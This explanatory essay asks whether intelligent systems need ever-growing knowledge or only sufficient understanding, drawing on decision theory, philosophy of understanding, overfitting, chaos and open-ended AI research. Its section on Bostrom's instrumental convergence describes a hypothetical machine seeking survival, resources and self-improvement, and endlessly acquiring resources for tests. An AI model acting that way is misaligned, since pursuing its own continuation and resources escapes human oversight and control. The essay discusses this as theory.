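# Whether advanced intelligence needs ever-growing knowledge or only sufficient understanding

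## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophers of knowledge disagree about how much information about the world an intelligent system, whether a person, an animal or a machine, needs to get things done. On one view, a highly intelligent system must keep adding to its knowledge and abilities, and never has enough. On the opposing view, intelligence consists in sufficient understanding, meaning a grasp of a domain good enough that further information would not improve what the system does in it. The answer affects how large engineers have to make an AI system and whether it should keep learning once people are using it.

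An early source of the unlimited view is the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1964 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger jefftk (2026) finds the passage increasingly relevant now that AI is automating parts of AI research. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) treats general intelligence as a continuum and lists four pathways past the human level, including larger models with more data and AI that improves itself.

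David Silver, who left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, holds perhaps the most ambitious version. He is known for reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) describes as training a model by trial and error with feedback instead of on historical data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver's investors Huang and Lin describe the planned system as "an agent learning endlessly from the consequences of its own actions". Their description states the company's goal but is not evidence that it can be reached.

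The strongest case for ever-growing knowledge is that the world holds far more than any system will ever have learned, and it keeps changing. A system that stops learning will eventually face a situation for which its knowledge is inadequate, and a rival that kept learning will handle it better. New knowledge also tends to help a system find more.

The case for sufficiency starts from the idea that a fact improves an agent's results only if it changes what the agent does. Decision theorists make this idea precise as the value of information. Once an agent picks the best action, more facts cannot improve its results, but storing and searching them still takes memory and time. Checkers is an example, because a computer program has provably solved it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue for endless learning in most deployed systems but concede that learning would not raise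 that program's win rate. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, sees a looser limit in chess, where superhuman programs still make moves that people can mostly follow, and leaves open whether superintelligence in general has bounds of this kind. Most of the disagreement, however, concerns large open worlds rather than small closed ones like board games.

### Learning, storing and improving

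Arguments for the unlimited view often conflate three claims: that an intelligent system must never stop learning, that it must store ever more, and that it must become ever more capable. A system can do one of these without another. A backup drive stores more every night without becoming more capable. A chess program plays better on a faster computer because it can look further ahead, though it has learned nothing new. A system can also learn every day without storing more, if each new estimate overwrites an old one.

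Learning without growth is common in practice. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a program that matches drivers with riders and keeps learning from the outcomes. Each decision moves a driver and so changes the problem the program faces next, and demand also shifts with the hour, the season and events such as concerts. Behdin and colleagues report that the system brought in over $30 million in additional revenue a year. Nothing in their account requires its memory to grow. In their formal treatment, an agent has a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that it can represent, and it learns by moving within that set as it gains experience, which it could do forever without the set growing.

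Whether an agent benefits from endless learning depends on its environment. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which "the best agents never stop learning". Only some problems fit this definition, and checkers is not one of them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the field for too often assuming the other kind of problem, in which a program learns backgammon or Go until it plays optimally and can then stop learning. The paper proposes treating learning as adaptation instead, with agents that keep improving and may never reach a solution. This is a proposal about what to study, and it does not establish that every intelligent agent must keep adapting.

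The classic defence of the claim about storage is the Knowledge Principle, which Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) put forward in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. It holds that to perform a complex task well, a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates. But Lenat and Feigenbaum also expected a qualitative change once a program crossed a threshold of knowledge. Their principle therefore allows that some amount of knowledge, though perhaps enormous, is enough.

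### Knowledge and understanding

Knowledge here means the facts someone holds. Understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, which makes it possible to derive facts and predict what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who knows that it is raining by opening their eyes but knows very little about why. Mechanics who understand engines, by contrast, can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorizes many facts from a textbook but understands very little.

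The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding is distinctive because a person combines pieces of information into a unified body. Its central feature is the "grasping of relations between items of information", and the information has to be true. Catherine Elgin relaxes the demand for truth. Copernicus wrongly held that the Earth travels around the sun in a circle, but Elgin argues that his theory was still a major advance in understanding over the one it replaced. Some philosophers doubt that understanding differs much from knowledge. Kareem Khalifa, for example, thinks the abilities involved in understanding are nothing special and are used in ordinary scientific work. Even if Khalifa is right, only some pieces of information let a person work out many others.

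Elgin also gives the sufficient view its boldest argument. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin compares two equations for a gas. The simple one, pV = nRT, relates pressure, volume and temperature and ignores the forces between molecules. The virial equation adds corrections for those forces:

pV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Scientists can make the gas law as precise as they like by adding terms. At low pressure the molecules are far apart and the added terms are close to zero. For nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the first correction changes the result by roughly two parts in ten thousand. Elgin argues that in such cases the extra terms are inert, and that they can do harm by drawing attention to things that make no difference, because too much information hides patterns.

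An obvious reply, which Elgin takes from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, is that people simplify because their minds are limited. If so, a machine with vastly more memory would need to simplify less. Elgin answers that someone who could calculate every detail of one drop falling from a tap would still not see that gravity is irrelevant to its shape at the breaking point, or that different liquids share that shape. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin even recommends idealized models to an omniscient God.

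The tap example seems to show that a mass of detail can fail to reveal a pattern. It is less clear that having the details does harm, since a mind with both equations could use the simple one when it fits. Elgin wants scientists to keep both, because a model that serves one purpose may fail another. The argument is therefore much more about which knowledge to use for a given question than about how much to have.

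Arithmetic shows how much storage an understanding of structure can save. A table of all products of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries. A schoolchild needs only the 100 products of single digits, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9, and a procedure for multiplying digit by digit, shifting each result according to its place, and adding. For 347 × 26, multiplying by 6 gives 42 + 240 + 1,800 = 2,082, multiplying by 20 gives 140 + 800 + 6,000 = 6,940, and the total is 9,022. The adding needs a second small table of single-digit sums, so the child stores about 200 items and some instructions. The procedure also handles four-digit numbers, which the big table doesn't cover. The big table is faster, because it takes one lookup instead of up to nine small multiplications and the adding up.

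A child can carry out the procedure by rote, but one who grasps why the shifts are there could adapt it to base eight. That is closer to what the philosophers mean by understanding.

By contrast, no rule gives a person's birthday from their name, and knowing 999 birthdays doesn't help to work out the thousandth. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits to record (the base-2 logarithm of 365), so a thousand take about 8,500 bits, however clever the system that stores them. Most real domains contain both facts that can be derived and facts that have to be stored. A doctor can derive a good deal from physiology but has to memorize or look up the names of drugs. How far understanding can replace stored knowledge therefore depends on how much structure the domain has.

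### Intelligence as success at goals

Definitions of intelligence differ in the role they give to knowledge. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 70-odd of them. V. A. C. Henmon's equates intelligence with "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", while Roger Schank's equates it with getting better over time. Legg and Hutter's own definition, now probably the best known in AI, mentions neither knowledge nor improvement. Under it, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

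*Universal Intelligence* (2007) tests Henmon's version by asking whether a library is intelligent. It argues that knowledge is not sufficient by itself, because an agent must be able to use it for some purpose. The paper grants that an agent may need to know many things to do well in some environments, but its definition doesn't specify how many. It also separates intelligence from experience. An agent that solves a hard problem at once may only have met it before, and one that solves it eventually may only have tried every option blindly, so the paper looks at how quickly the agent adapts. François Chollet later built a definition on a similar idea, intelligence as efficient learning.

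The formal version, which Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, worked out, scores an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The formula does not measure how much the agent has stored. The score cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1. Environments above a given level of complexity contribute less in total as that level rises, so an agent could do badly in every environment above a high enough level and lose little of its score.

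That last feature comes from a contestable choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity, to justify the weights. If complicated environments counted as much as simple ones, an agent with modest knowledge might look much worse.

### How a language model is trained

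Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this with a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of parameters, and their values hold whatever the model has learned. A model stores both facts, such as a celebrity's birthday, and procedures, such as long multiplication, in this one shared set of numbers.

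Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The parameters start out random. The training program feeds in text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this over often trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning, which comes later and is much shorter, adjusts the same parameters so that the pretrained model follows instructions or does a particular task.

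Engineers track progress by the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Researchers report the average over many tokens, and lower is better. The loss measures only how well the model predicts text, so a low pretraining loss does not guarantee a useful model after fine-tuning.

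### Overfitting

A low loss on the training examples can also mislead in a more basic way. Suppose a quantity y is always twice x, but the instrument measuring it is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low. At x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 it reads 3, 3, 7 and 7. Someone who sees only these readings fits three curves to them and uses each to predict y at x = 5, where the true value is 10.

| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Average squared error on the four readings | Prediction at x = 5 | Distance from the truth |
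|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 4.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sloping line | 2 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Cubic curve | 4 | 0 | −5 | 15 |

The flat line is too simple to follow the rise, which is called underfitting. The cubic is flexible enough to pass through every reading exactly, so it fits the instrument's errors as well as the pattern. This is called overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones gets worse. Overfitting is hard to spot partly because the damage may not show everywhere. At x = 2.5, in the middle of the readings, the cubic happens to give exactly the right answer.

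The sloping line predicts best although it misses all four readings. It is a small case of what Elgin calls a felicitous falsehood, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Elgin's book *True Enough* lists curve smoothing among the examples. If the cubic were fitted to four hundred noisy readings over the same range instead of four, it would settle close to the true line there, because the errors would largely cancel. Its problem was therefore not too much information. Overfitting is a reason to stop fitting the same evidence ever more closely, and gathering more evidence is one of the standard cures.

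Large neural networks can have more parameters than training examples and still predict new examples well, for reasons researchers only partly understand, so the number of parameters alone doesn't show whether a model has overfit. The usual test is to hold some examples back from training and track the loss on them. When that loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model has begun to overfit.

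## A machine with a fixed goal: when learning stops paying

Overfitting is a fault in how a learner uses the evidence it has. Whether the learner should gather more evidence is a separate question, and it is easiest to answer for an agent that values knowledge only as a means to its goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips feels no curiosity, so it will study metallurgy only if that leads to more paperclips.

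### Why most goals give a reason to learn

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine with a fixed goal would usually want to learn a good deal. He starts from the idea that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an extremely capable machine could have the sole final goal of calculating more decimals of pi. Certain intermediate goals would help a machine whatever its final goal. A machine that survives can keep working, and one with more energy and materials can usually get more done. Better reasoning makes success more likely by improving the machine's decisions. Bostrom therefore expects many kinds of agent to seek cognitive improvement and to value "many kinds of information".

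Bostrom gives more space to the exceptions than to the rule. He argues that even a rational agent may have little reason to remove the contradictions from its beliefs. If its probabilities don't add up, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by ignoring the problem and saves the effort of finding the contradictions. An agent with access to reliable experts may also need little knowledge itself. And where knowledge takes time to acquire or memory to store, an agent may do better with less of it. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

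Some of these exceptions apply more widely than others. The sea squirt can safely lose brain tissue because it will never need another rock, but an animal that might have to move again could later need what it had lost. Reliable advisers reduce what one agent has to know, but somebody still has to know it, and the agent needs enough knowledge to tell a good adviser from a bad one. The time and memory that learning takes matter much more widely, since every real agent has a finite amount of both.

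Bostrom expects an agent's demand for intelligence to be enormous if its goal has no natural limit and it could become the first superintelligence, because extra ability might let it shape the whole future to its liking. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats how much ability it could gain for its effort as an open problem. In the scenario Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so self-improvement soon stops being worthwhile. Yudkowsky counters this scenario with the history of human evolution, in which later gains in cognition did not take exponentially longer than earlier ones.

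### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theorists judge whether a piece of information is worth getting by comparing the resources needed to get it with the value of information. This value is how much better an agent would do on average, weighting each outcome by its probability, if it decided with the information rather than without it.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A yields 100 for certain. Option B yields either 120 or 60, with equal chance, so it averages 90. Without more information, the agent takes A and gets 100. If it could learn what B would yield before choosing, it would take B half the time and get 120, and take A the other half and get 100, for an average of 110. Perfect information about B is therefore worth 10, and nothing the agent could learn about B is worth more.

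Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether B pays 120 or 60, a favorable result raises the probability that B pays 120 from 0.5 to 0.8. B is then worth 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 60 = 108, so the agent chooses it. After an unfavorable result, the agent stays with A. The two results are equally likely, so the agent averages 104, and the test is worth 4.

With two such independent tests, the agent should take B only if both results are favorable, because a split leaves the probability at 0.5. Both are favorable with probability 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, and B is then worth about 116.5. That makes the pair of tests worth 5.6. With three tests, the agent follows the majority. The table shows how the agent fares if each test costs 1.5 and it has to fix the number of tests in advance.

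| Number of tests | Value of the tests | Added by the last test | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 5.60 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 6.88 | 1.28 | 4.50 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 7.65 | 0.77 | 6.00 | 1.65 |

Two tests are best. The agent will still pick the worse option 20% of the time. A third test would reduce that figure, so strictly speaking the agent's understanding is not sufficient, but the test would cost more than the improvement brings in.

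An agent that could see each result before deciding whether to run the next test would do better still. After an unfavorable first result, a second test cannot lead it to take B, so it should stop. It would therefore run the second test only half the time, raising its net gain from 2.60 to 3.35.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, worked out the general rule for how many independent tests an agent should buy as the price falls, if it chooses the number in advance. The value of each further test eventually falls exponentially, so the best number of tests grows only logarithmically as the price falls. The example follows the same pattern, with nine tests best at a price of 0.15 each, eighteen at 0.015, and twenty-seven at 0.0015. The number has no upper limit, but each tenfold cut in price adds only nine tests, and the total value of all the tests stays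 below 10.

Returns can increase before they diminish. Suppose the tests are only 60% accurate. One favorable result raises the probability to 0.6, at which B is worth 96. The agent would still take A, so a single test is worth nothing. Two favorable results raise B's worth to about 101.5, which makes a pair of tests worth 0.4, and three tests are worth 0.88. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that a first small amount of information can be worthless even when a larger amount is valuable. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how one measures the amount, and that under one natural measure returns do diminish throughout. Even so, an agent that buys information test by test cannot conclude that it knows enough merely because the next result would not change its choice.

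### Good's theorem

I. J. Good, who had earlier predicted the intelligence explosion, proved in 1967 that an agent expects to do at least as well by looking at free information before deciding as by deciding straight away. It expects to do better if some possible finding would change its choice. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of this in a note from the 1920s, published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another version to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

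The proof, which Torsell sets out step by step, needs little more than one inequality. For each act j and each possible finding k, let f(j, k) be the probability of the finding multiplied by what the agent would expect from the act after making it. An agent that decides now must pick a single act for all findings, so the best it can expect is the largest total, max_j Σ_k f(j, k). An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each finding separately, and expects Σ_k max_j f(j, k). And

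Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k)

because the agent that looks is always free to ignore the finding and do what it would have done anyway. In the example with one test, A contributes 50 for each of the two results, for a total of 100. The agent that looks replaces one of those 50s with 54, which is half of 108, and so arrives at 104.

The guarantee covers only averages. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives a case in which learning a true fact does harm. Someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go out, but it is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. By Good's result, someone who has not yet looked should expect the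 chance of being helped to outweigh the chance of being misled in this way.

The theorem also rests on assumptions that can fail. Good stated the most obvious one, "provided that the cost is negligible". Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that looking must not alter the thing observed, as lighting a match to check that it is dry does. The agent must also revise its probabilities correctly, choose the best act afterward, and know in advance that it will do both. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that an agent unsure whether it will revise correctly is sometimes rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Bostrom notes two more simplifying assumptions, that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind.

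Neth's point matters for machine learning because training a neural network is not guaranteed to revise probabilities correctly. Evidence that more training made some model worse would therefore not contradict Good.

Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem gives limited support to the idea that an intelligent agent must keep learning. It shows that free information does no harm on average, but information is rarely free. Pettigrew concludes that an agent preparing for one particular decision should stop inquiring when nothing it could still find out would change its mind, or when anything that might change it would take too many resources to find out. But someone who values accurate beliefs for their own sake, and is not yet certain, can nearly always expect some further inquiry to improve their beliefs, though that inquiry may be impossible or take too many resources.

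### Paperclips and cheesecake

Bostrom also describes an agent that would never stop checking its work. Its goal is to make 32 paperclips, but after making them it cannot be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specifications. Suppose the chance of a remaining fault is 1 in 1,000, and each check halves that chance by finding and fixing the fault. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.0005 and the tenth by about 0.000001, and the gains never reach zero. Bostrom concludes that the agent would go on testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, "so long as there were no alternative action" from which it expected to gain more.

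Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a machine that does stop learning. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would not need the emotion of curiosity, because it could estimate the value of information and investigate accordingly. They consider the objection that the value of some discoveries can't be estimated, as when a person pokes at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and finds buried treasure. They answer that a machine could study past cases like this, learn roughly which kinds of oddities tend to be worth investigating, and set aside some time for them. It would always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but would examine discolored soil only when that took little effort.

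A machine that explores in this way will eventually have explored enough. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a machine that wants to eat as many cheesecakes as possible, as tasty as possible. It cannot calculate the best recipe, so it has to try the candidates. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years, and one galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake. Once the expected gains from further trials had become infinitesimal, it would switch all at once, turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest kind it had found, and eat that until the end of time. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this would not be foolish. A human would find such a life boring, but the machine has no preference against boredom.

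Both machines take whatever action has the highest expected value, but they differ in what else they could do with their resources. A 33rd paperclip is worth nothing to Bostrom's agent, so it has no better use for its spare metal and energy than another check. The cheesecake maker could turn any matter it uses for experiments into more of the best cheesecake it knows how to make. Using a second galaxy for experiments would take up to a billionth of everything it will ever have. It should do so only if it expects to improve its cheesecakes by about a billionth or more, so it searches for a long time but eventually stops.

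Oddly, the paperclip maker in the earlier example never finishes testing even though its goal is modest, because its tests use up nothing it cares about. If each test used up even a little of something it valued, it would stop as soon as the next test was worth less than that. The cheesecake maker has a limitless appetite, but it eventually stops learning for good because learning always uses up something it values. If it wanted only a thousand cakes and had far more resources than it needed, it could keep looking for a slightly better recipe long after its million years were up.

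Bostrom's agent is a weak example of ever-growing knowledge. After a thousand checks, it is only slightly more confident than after the first that it has made 32 good paperclips. It may keep adding testing equipment without limit, but it learns hardly anything more about the world.

The cheesecake maker's permanent stop also depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's stated assumption that tastiness stays the same once the machine has learned it. They also suppose that the machine, while exploring, tries any technology with the slightest chance of helping. If its tastes drifted or a rival introduced something new, exploring would become worthwhile again, and if the environment kept supplying useful information, the machine might never reach a last experiment. Even in the stable case, it would presumably keep taking readings from its ovens. A reading that leads it to turn down the heat is useful information,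 even though the machine can forget it a minute later.

### Limits from chaos

Any of these agents that stops learning does so because further information is worth too little. An agent may also have to stop because nobody can get the information it wants. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos puts some useful knowledge beyond the reach of any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but Heninger and Johnson report that after about 10 days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's historical climate records.

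Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simpler case. Each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or roughly 244 million, enough to turn an atom-sized error into a disk-sized one. To predict one more bounce, a player would have to measure the ball's starting position five times as precisely. A millionfold improvement would let them predict fewer than nine more. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. They add that quantum physics rules out perfect precision, so a greater intelligence cannot get around the problem by building better instruments.

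Suppose that B in the earlier example is a crop whose yield depends on the weather three weeks from now, and that no forecast that far ahead beats the historical odds. The agent takes A and gets 100. Perfect information would still be worth 10, but none is available. Learning no longer helps the agent, even though its understanding, unlike that of a program that has solved checkers, is insufficient.

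People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Heninger and Johnson concede that one can often predict a chaotic system's statistics but not its course, though in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. Their critics object mainly that an agent doesn't have to predict what it can control or avoid. Heninger observes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it to them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* takes this as a refutation, arguing that if skilled people can keep scoring by avoiding the chaos, then the chaos sets no clear ceiling on skill. The commenter adds that fast correction can replace long forecasts. For example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but high-speed control systems keep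 it in place by correcting small deviations before they grow.

Controlling an outcome can even be worth more than predicting it. A perfect forecast for option B is worth 10, because the agent can take A when B would turn out badly. An irrigation system that ensured B yielded 120 would be worth 20.

The same commenter imagines an agent with two possible actions. One leads into an environment that nobody can predict even a step ahead, and the other always earns the maximum reward. The agent will learn to take the reward every time and will never need to learn about the chaotic environment. The commenter uses this example to argue that chaos does not limit how effective an AI can be, but it also clearly illustrates sufficient understanding. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly suggests that a capable planner would avoid plans that rely on predicting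 unpredictable things.

Such plans are not always available, and some are expensive. A farmer can't avoid the weather, and irrigation costs money. An agent that can neither avoid a chaotic process nor control it at a reasonable expense will suffer losses that no amount of learning can prevent. But this limits particular predictions and doesn't settle how much the agent could usefully learn about everything else. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that humans live among the same chaotic systems and still make plans that work, so the presence of chaos cannot show that planning is hopeless. A superintelligence would instead be limited if people had already found nearly all the regularities there are to find. According to the post, there is no principled reason to assume that few remain, though it gives no estimate.

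## The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, and a formal test of it

If many regularities in the world remain undiscovered, a system that keeps finding them could eventually outdo every system that stops. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) makes the stronger claim that an AI system has to be open-ended to be superhuman at all. Roughly, this means that it must keep producing things that are new to people and that people can learn from.

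### Novelty and learnability

Their definition involves an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, scientific papers or strategies for a game. Having seen the first t artifacts, the observer predicts artifact number T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far off the prediction is. The system is open-ended for this observer if the expected loss meets two conditions:

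Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Under the first condition, no matter when an observer stops watching, there will always be even less predictable artifacts to come. Under the second, watching for longer always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows only random static fails the first condition. The observer can learn that every level of brightness is equally likely, but after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. If somebody keeps switching the set to channels with unrelated kinds of noise, it fails the second condition, because each switch may surprise the observer, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

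Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. An aerospace engineering student finds them both surprising and instructive, so of the three, the system is open-ended only for the student.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, had required only that something new to the observer keep appearing from time to time, forever. They admit that a machine counting ever higher would pass with a naive observer. It would fail the stricter test, because anyone who has grasped the rule can predict every later number.

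### AlphaGo and AdA

The paper's first main example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players. It improved by playing against itself, and the artifacts are the successive strategies it reached during training. They include winning moves that professionals would rarely have played. People who study its games do better against the program but lose again to its later strategies.

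The second example is AdA (Adaptive Agent), which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA moves and combines objects in a simulated three-dimensional world whose rules differ from task to task and are often hidden. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The team combined 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games to make 25 billion tasks, and a program kept selecting the ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA. After 100 billion training steps, AdA could work out most unfamiliar tasks by trial and error within minutes. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

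Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended only for a limited time. They say its novelty began to level off after about one month of training, and they attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the limited size of the network. Their evidence is indirect, because the Adaptive Agents Team measured AdA's scores, not how much it surprised observers. The team did report that gains had slowed for models of every size it compared, although it had not trained them until improvement stopped. It also found that larger networks scored higher and that a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, which is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' explanation.

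AdA can still learn after its training ends. Its parameters no longer change, but in an unfamiliar task it experiments, remembers what happened and usually does better on the next attempt. It clears its memory before starting another task. A system can therefore stop adding to its permanent skills and still learn what each new situation requires.

The paper gives language models of the kind available in 2024 as an example of systems that are not open-ended. Their developers trained them on fixed datasets, so an observer who had fully modelled the data would eventually find nothing new in the output. The output may still seem endlessly novel to people, because nobody can remember that much text. Hughes and colleagues allow that regular retraining, or new material in a model's input, could make such models open-ended.

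Hughes and colleagues also argue that "a vast, static trove of data" is not what matters most. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a suitable order will keep finding surprising articles that the earlier ones help to explain, at least until their memory is full. In a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography, the articles soon run out, but people still make discoveries in narrow fields by experiment and reasoning. Hughes and colleagues add that human technology stays open-ended only because people can compress what they know into a form their collective memory can hold.

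### From superhuman to open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue in a few lines that a superhuman AI must be open-ended. They reason that people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, and that a superhuman AI can, by definition, accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.

The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended needs a further premise. Superhuman intelligence, as Hughes and colleagues define it, is about how well a system performs, while open-endedness is about how its output changes over time. A program that played Go perfectly would beat every human without ever changing its strategy. Hughes and colleagues come close to this case when they note that an oracle who knew the perfect strategy would find nothing novel in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. They also grant that an automatic process for building AI need not produce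 anything new after passing a Turing test, if passing was its objective. Sigaud and colleagues describe a more general case, in which the environment doesn't change and the supply of new goals isn't endless. An agent may then eventually learn enough to achieve, on the first attempt, any goal it will ever meet.

Including endless discovery among the tasks would fill the gap, because a system that stopped discovering things would fail at that task, and people who continued would eventually overtake it. But this makes the claim true almost by definition, and it leaves open whether fields such as medicine or engineering require endless discovery.

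In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Google DeepMind, set a finite bar instead. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. That would surely take a great deal of invention, but only until the contest ends. Hughes and colleagues call a system with this weaker property "finitely open-ended", and they describe AdA that way.

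Another difficulty is that open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that if people can no longer understand what a system produces, the output is no longer learnable for them and the system is no longer open-ended. Being superhuman therefore does not guarantee being open-ended for human observers, since a system could lose the property by becoming too capable. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a reason to build systems that help people keep understanding them, which is a sensible aim for safety.

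In 2024, Hughes and colleagues expected that progress from scaling up models on passively collected data would soon level off, and called the models of the time limited in their ability to discover new knowledge. AI systems have since made major discoveries, including two listed by Genewein and colleagues: faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, and a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. These results don't refute the 2024 paper, which had recommended combining language models with search and an external check on their answers. AlphaEvolve, the system that found the matrix algorithms, does this by generating candidate programs, testing them and improving the best.

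In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that even the strongest systems are not yet open-ended, because people still supply the concepts these systems use to search and the tests that define success. Cao and Yang ask whether a model with no concept of number would form one after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, and then reuse it elsewhere. They say no current system does this. They consider a new concept worth adding if it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more in total than its own length, and also makes some problems solvable for the first time. A concept that takes 50 bits to state and saves 10 bits on each of 20 problems would reduce the total length by 150 bits.

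If Cao and Yang are right, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, without being open-ended in the relevant sense. That counts against the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, within a single field where a computer can check the answers. Defenders of the claim would reply that a general intelligence also has to work in fields where nobody yet knows what a good answer looks like.

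### The information a reward requires

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to the definition itself in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They observe that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring any information that helps it perform better.

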